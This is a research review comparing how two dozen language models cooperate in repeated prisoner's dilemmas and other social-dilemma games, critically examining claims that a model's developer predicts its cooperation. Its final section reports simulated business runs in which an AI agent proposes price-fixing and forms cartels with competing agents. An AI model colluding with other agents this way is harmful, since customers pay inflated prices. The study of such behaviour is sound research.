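Comparisons between developers are hard to interpret when experiments use different prompts, payoffs and partners. Affonso reduced this problem by giving 25 models from seven developers the same 38 games with the same style of prompt. The models were similar in strategic skill, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The data support a narrower claim than Affonso's conclusion that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or use of reasoning.

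### Twenty-five models in the same games

The cooperation rates are averages over ten games, although one of Affonso's figures labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates. Four of the ten are prisoner's dilemmas and three are public goods games. In the other three, players harvest a shared stock that collapses if they take too much, split a restaurant bill equally after choosing a cheap or an expensive dish, or decide whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't full.

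In the harshest prisoner's dilemma, players would score higher by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. Two cooperators get 3 points each and a lone defector gets 7, so players who took turns would average 3.5. In the bar game, it is unclear which choice should count as cooperative.

Most games lasted ten rounds. The models knew this, saw the full record of play and chose between moves labelled with neutral letters. Affonso also planned tests with other stories and goals, but did not run them at scale.

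The nine most expensive models, which Affonso calls frontier models, played only against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, once in each condition. The other 16 played the programs and one another, with five repetitions planned for each pairing. These are the results for 18 of the 25:

| Model | Partners | Cooperation rate | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
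| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programs | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Programs | 70.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Programs | 70.4% | 90.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Programs | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Programs | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Programs | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Programs | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programs | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
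| GPT-5.3 | Programs | 23.0% | 34.0% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Programs and models | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Programs and models | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Programs and models | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Programs and models | 38.5% | 62.9% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Programs and models | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Programs and models | 15.1% | 35.0% | 5.9% |
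| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Programs and models | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Programs and models | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Programs and models | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5% of rounds, close to the most that a strict reciprocator could have reached with the same partners. Those partners cooperated in about 72% of the first nine rounds, so a player who cooperated in the first round and then copied them exactly would have cooperated 75% of the time. The model's defections were therefore not necessarily attempts to exploit its partners, even though it defected in more than a quarter of rounds.

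Averaging over friendly and hostile partners can also make all-or-nothing play look moderate. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) gives the usual human cooperation rate in prisoner's dilemma experiments as 20 to 50% and reports that none of 12 language models fell within that range. Each either cooperated far more than people do or never cooperated. Twelve of Affonso's 25 models do fall within the range, but so would a model that always copied its partner, if its partners cooperated 40% of the time.

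### How much the developer explains

Affonso's claim about developers rests on company averages and was not formally tested, because most companies have only a few models in the sample. In a rough check using the published rates, grouping the 25 models by developer accounts for 40% of the variance in their cooperation rates. Randomly sorting them into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Splitting them into the nine frontier models and the other 16 accounts for 36%, compared with 4% for a random split. Frontier status is therefore at least as good a predictor of cooperation as the developer.

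The two tiers also had different partners. Claude Haiku 4.5's partners cooperated in 50% of the first nine rounds, while Opus 4.6's did so in 72%. If Haiku had responded to cooperation and defection just as it did, but with partners as cooperative as Opus's, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the first round instead of 37%. The difference in partners could therefore explain up to 14 of the 32 points between the two models. The true share is probably smaller, because Opus's partners cooperated partly in response to Opus.

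The number of games per model also varied, from 1,529 to 4,532 among the 16 smaller models, although these were supposed to follow the same schedule. Even within this group, some models may therefore have met more hostile partners than others.

The fairest comparison between developers is among the nine frontier models, which all faced the same set of programs. The four Claude models cooperated 69 to 72% of the time, the two Gemini models 36 and 56%, and the three GPT models 23 to 54%. This is good evidence that these Claude models were more cooperative in these games, but weaker evidence about Anthropic in general, because the four models are closely related and so don't test the company's methods independently.

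Among the smaller models, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash all cooperated more than Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The cooperation rates of OpenAI's small models alone covered most of the range, from 1.5 to 50.3%.

Reasoning had little effect on cooperation in this experiment. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it, and the corresponding rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 28.5% and 26.5%. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more often (36.6%) than its ordinary model V3 (31.0%), whereas Backmann and colleagues had found R1 slightly less cooperative than V3.

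Affonso suggests that the differences come from training. Anthropic uses constitutional AI, in which a model learns partly by judging answers against written principles, and Affonso thinks this may shape behaviour more consistently than human ratings do. As support, Affonso compared the wording of the models' written reasons. The Claude models' reasons resembled one another and mentioned fairness unusually often. OpenAI's models were closer in wording to other companies' models than to each other. When the Claude models were excluded, models from the same company were on average no more alike than models from different companies.

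Affonso acknowledges that the comparison of words does not establish the cause. It counts slightly against the idea that a shared way of reasoning produces shared behaviour, because Haiku's reasons resembled Opus's but its cooperation rate was 32 points lower. A proper test would train copies of one model by both methods and have them play the same games.

A model's cooperation in one kind of game doesn't always predict its trust in another. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in only 20% of rounds in the ten cooperation games, but it scored 0.59 in trust games on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly above the average of 0.57 for Anthropic's models.

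### Trends from one generation to the next

Affonso describes OpenAI's cooperation rate as falling from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations. The sequence is GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, so the models differ in size as well as generation. Nano models cooperated less than Mini models of the same generation, so ending the sequence with a Nano model exaggerates the decline.

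Cooperation still fell across generations within each of OpenAI's small model sizes. The Mini models went from 50.3% to 38.5% and then 6.3%, and the Nano models from 15.1% to 1.5%. OpenAI's larger models show no such trend. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0% and GPT-5.4 48.4%.

From GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 Mini, cooperation fell by a factor of eight and defection nearly doubled, from about 50% to 94%. Affonso warns that a company making this switch would find the new model defecting 33 times as often, but that figure is a ratio of cooperation rates for GPT-5 Nano. The warning is still sensible, because a purchasing agent that used to cooperate half the time would now hardly ever do so.

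In Google's small models, by contrast, cooperation rose with each generation, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. This comparison is better than the one for OpenAI because all three are Flash models that Affonso tested in the same way. But in Google's larger models, cooperation fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

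Together, these changes reversed which company's small model cooperated more. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was nearly twice as cooperative as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash was nine times as cooperative as OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

### The last round

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds, although its partners could no longer punish a defection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5 behaved similarly, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in only 32%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds but never in the tenth, which was the last. Gemini 3.1 Pro also never cooperated in the last round, and GPT-4.1 cooperated in 1.5% of last rounds. Affonso puts the usual rate for people at 10 to 20%.

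Affonso interprets this as a difference in motive, with Claude valuing cooperation for its own sake and Gemini using it to earn the partner's trust before a final defection. But Affonso cannot rule out that Claude simply did not apply the logic of the last round.

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 play 20 rounds against programs, with instructions adapted from an experiment on people. Each player received 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 7 and the cooperator 2.

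The researchers varied the partner's reputation, strategy and facial expressions. Its reputation was cooperative, competitive or unknown. Its strategy was either generous, rewarding cooperation and often overlooking defection, or extortionate, cooperating just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the model while taking the larger share. After each round, the model saw a picture of the partner's face, which could show, for example, joy at mutual cooperation or regret at having missed a chance to exploit the model. Each model played ten games in each of the 18 combinations.

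Over the whole game, the three models cooperated at similar rates (56.7% for Claude, 54.4% for GPT-5.2 and 52.3% for Gemini). Together, they cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. But in the last round against a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. If the reputation was bad, it cooperated more often when the partner's face had looked cooperative.

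These results fit Affonso's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 59% of last rounds, averaged across friendly and hostile partners. They also fit Pal and colleagues' ten-round games, where GPT-5 defected only in the last round and Claude Sonnet 4 never defected. In all three experiments, a recent Claude model cooperated to the end with at least some partners, while a recent OpenAI model usually did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, defecting in most last rounds, as was GPT-4o, which cooperated throughout Pal and colleagues' games.

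The Gemini results are harder to reconcile. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last rounds of Affonso's study, whereas Gemini 3 often did in de Melo and colleagues' study. De Melo and colleagues' prompt described some partners as wanting the best result for both players, while Affonso's gave no such information. That difference may have been enough to change how the model played.

De Melo and colleagues also tested whether the models understood payoffs, using a game in which cooperating always earns more. The three recent models cooperated every time. Three older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, cooperated only about 60% of the time, often defecting to match a partner who had defected. A general failure to understand payoffs is therefore unlikely to explain Claude's cooperation in last rounds, although this game does not test whether a model recognises what changes when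 no rounds remain.

The amount at stake in the last round is small. If both players cooperate for 20 rounds, each gets 100 points. If one defects only in the last round, that player gets 102 and the other 97. The difference would matter more in a business deal where the largest payment comes last.

### Reciprocators and grudge-holders

Affonso also sorts the models by how they respond to a partner's last move. Strict reciprocators cooperate more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 10% after defection. Grudge-holders also cooperate more than 60% of the time after cooperation, but less than 3% after defection. The Claude models count as strict reciprocators and the three Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders.

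GPT-4.1 forgave 1.5% of defections, which makes it a grudge-holder by Affonso's definition, although Affonso classes it as a reciprocator. Models in different groups can also behave almost identically. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after 5 of 181, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The label has a more basic problem. Affonso compares the grudge-holders to grim trigger and Claude to tit-for-tat, but both strategies always defect right after a partner defects. They differ only in how they treat a partner that has gone back to cooperating.

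The rate of cooperation after a partner cooperates is therefore more informative about grudges. A model that copied its partner's previous move for nine rounds and always defected in the tenth would cooperate after about eight in nine of its partner's cooperative moves, or 89%. Gemini 3 Flash's rate was 83.6%, not far below that, so it probably played more like tit-for-tat with a final defection than like grim trigger.

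GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini defected almost regardless of what their partners did. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated less often after cooperation (14% of the time) than after defection (22%), whereas Pal and colleagues had found that the same model cooperated in every answer after mutual cooperation. The way Affonso labelled the moves may be part of the reason. According to the supplement, the letter for cooperation could change between rounds, though the sample prompt shows fixed letters. If the letters did change, a weaker model could easily have misread the record, and some low cooperation rates would reflect confusion.

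### Larger and smaller versions

*LLMs play prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post, describes a benchmark in which more than 100 models played about 10,000 games. In each game, two models talk, and then each decides whether to defect by giving evidence against the other. A model wins only if it gives evidence and its partner does not. Within a series, the larger versions defected less.

Each of the 100 models played about 200 games, or about two against each other model. That is enough to estimate a model's overall defection rate roughly, but not how it treats a particular partner. The post doesn't report how many series showed the trend or how large it was. Because the scoring rewards betrayal more than mutual cooperation, the rankings are a poor guide to which models would do well in ordinary repeated play. Even so, the correlation between defecting and winning was below 0.5, and GLM-4.5, a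 Chinese model, ranked in the top 15 while mostly cooperating.

Affonso's results agree with the post for models tested in the same part of the experiment. There, GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated more than GPT-4.1 Nano, and GPT-5 Mini cooperated slightly more than GPT-5 Nano. The larger Claude and GPT-4.1 models cooperated even more, but they had different partners, so comparing them with the smaller models isn't fair.

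Size within a series is a better measure of capability than release date, because the models share more of their training. It is still imperfect because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones or to do well on a narrower set of tasks, and either could change how readily a model cooperates.

### Claude, Gemini and GPT across experiments

Several researchers have generalized about each developer's models. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Google's models as ruthless, OpenAI's as cooperative and Anthropic's as forgiving. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, sees the same difference between Google's and OpenAI's models, and says that which strategies take over correlates most strongly with the developer.

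The table below ranks the three companies' models from most to least cooperative in each experiment. Most figures are cooperation rates, but those for Pal and colleagues are the share of opening moves that were cooperative. Those for Zúñiga Bolívar are the share of runs that aggressive strategies won when all types started in equal numbers, averaged over three prompts, so a lower figure means more cooperation.

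| Experiment | Goal or instruction | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues, ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates | Rules only | GPT-4 (100%), Claude 2 (10%) |
| Vallinder and Hughes, donor game over ten generations | Finish with as many units as possible | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros, 10% chance of ending each round | Maximise total score | Claude 3 Haiku (95.8%), GPT-4o mini (95.7%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (92.5%) |
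| Payne and Alloui-Cros, 75% chance of ending | Maximise total score | GPT-4o mini (95.7%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.2%) |
| Pal and colleagues, opening move | Rules only | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 (100%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (82%) |
| Pal and colleagues, opening move | Maximise your own points | GPT-5 (100%), then Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0%) |
| Tewolde and colleagues, single-round prisoner's dilemma | Maximise your own points | GPT-4o (about 50%), then Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 (almost never) |
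| Zúñiga Bolívar, written strategies under selection | Be aggressive, cooperative or neutral | GPT-5.4 Mini (6%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (10%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (16%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (20%) |
| Affonso, frontier models | Rules only | Claude Opus 4.6 (71.5%), Gemini 3 Pro (56.2%), GPT-5.4 (48.4%) |
| Affonso, smaller models | Rules only | Gemini 3 Flash (56.8%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.8%), GPT-5 Mini (6.3%) |
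| de Melo and colleagues, older models | Instructions adapted from an experiment on people | Claude 3.5 (56.8%), Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o (42.9%) |
| de Melo and colleagues, newer models | Instructions adapted from an experiment on people | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (56.7%), GPT-5.2 (54.4%), Gemini 3 (52.3%) |

Each company comes first in at least one of the 12 comparisons. Anthropic and OpenAI each lead alone in five, but two of Anthropic's leads are too small to matter, one in the long matches and one among the newer models that de Melo and colleagues tested.

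### Why the order reverses

Some reversals occur between experiments that used the same model versions, so a change of model cannot explain them. When Pal and colleagues changed one sentence, GPT-5 went from sharing first place to being the only one of the four models that opened with cooperation. When Payne and Alloui-Cros lowered the chance of another round, the gap between GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash grew from about three points to more than 90, because only Gemini adapted to the shorter matches.

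GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model in Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment, yet it always defected in Kundu and colleagues' single-round prisoner's dilemmas, regardless of the similarity to its partner stated in the prompt. In the first experiment, it wrote strategies for matches of 1,000 rounds, many of them under instructions to be cooperative. In the second, it made only one move, so defecting could not harm cooperation in later rounds. The two results are compatible if the model cooperates when repetition makes it worthwhile.

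Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3% of the time in Affonso's study, but in Li and Shirado's single rounds it cooperated 96 times out of 100 in one game and every time in the other. Self-interest would predict less cooperation in Li and Shirado's single rounds than in Affonso's study. The choices also differed. Affonso's models chose between neutral letters, while Li and Shirado's chose whether to give points to a partner or contribute to a group.

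GPT-4o's rank also depends on which models it is compared with. It ranked last in the donor game and among the older models that de Melo and colleagues tested. It ranked first, with a cooperation rate of only about 50%, in Tewolde and colleagues' single rounds, where the newer models hardly ever cooperated.

A reversal in the ranking of developers can clearly be attributed to a change of model version only when the experiment stays the same. The clearest example is in Affonso's games, where OpenAI's and Google's small models swapped places. The ranking also depends on whether large or small models are compared. Anthropic ranks first among Affonso's frontier models but second, behind Gemini 3 Flash, among the smaller models listed.

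Other reversals could come from newer models or from changes in the experiments. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that OpenAI came last in the donor game and first in the later selection experiment, and suggests that a model's generation matters as well as its developer. But the game, the instructions and the way strategies spread also differed between the two experiments. Claude defected 90% of the time against a trusting partner in 2023 but led many later comparisons, and that change could also have either cause.

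Zúñiga Bolívar's figures also show that the prompt mattered more than the emphasis on developers suggests. Averaged over the three prompts, the ratio of aggressive to cooperative payoffs was 0.62 for GPT-5.4 Mini, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.84 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two Gemini models differed more from each other than Gemini 2.5 Flash did from Claude. Changing the prompt moved GPT-5.4 Mini's ratio from 0.45 to 0.83, a larger difference than that between the highest and lowest of the four averages.

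Two models can nevertheless rank the same way across different experiments. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than Gemini 2.5 Flash in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, in Backmann and colleagues' games with and without a moral story, and in Affonso's ten games. These experiments used different partners, payoffs and instructions, so the consistent result is evidence about the two models themselves, though not about their successors.

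### Models released since mid-2026

Huynh and colleagues tested some of the newest models in a collective-risk game for larger groups. Groups of six Claude Haiku 4.5 agents or six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the contribution target. Groups of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Luna reached it 75 to 80% of the time, depending on the risk.

Some mixed groups performed differently from what these figures would suggest. Groups of one Claude agent and five GPT-5.6 Luna agents reached the target in only 53% of games, less often than groups of six GPT-5.6 Luna agents. Groups of five Claude agents and one Qwen3-235B agent always succeeded, although Qwen typically gave slightly less than its share, so at least some of the Claude agents must have made up the shortfall. Gemini agents seldom did so, and groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent usually failed.

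The evidence on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, comes from simulated businesses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes results from Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a small vending business. Claude Fable 5 did best at high effort rather than maximum effort, so more reasoning did not always help.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices when it competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

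A cartel solves a social dilemma among sellers, since each could gain by undercutting the agreed price but all earn more if nobody does. Their customers pay higher prices as a result. Fable 5 sent about six times as many messages as Opus 4.8, so it may have formed more cartels only because it dealt with its competitors more.
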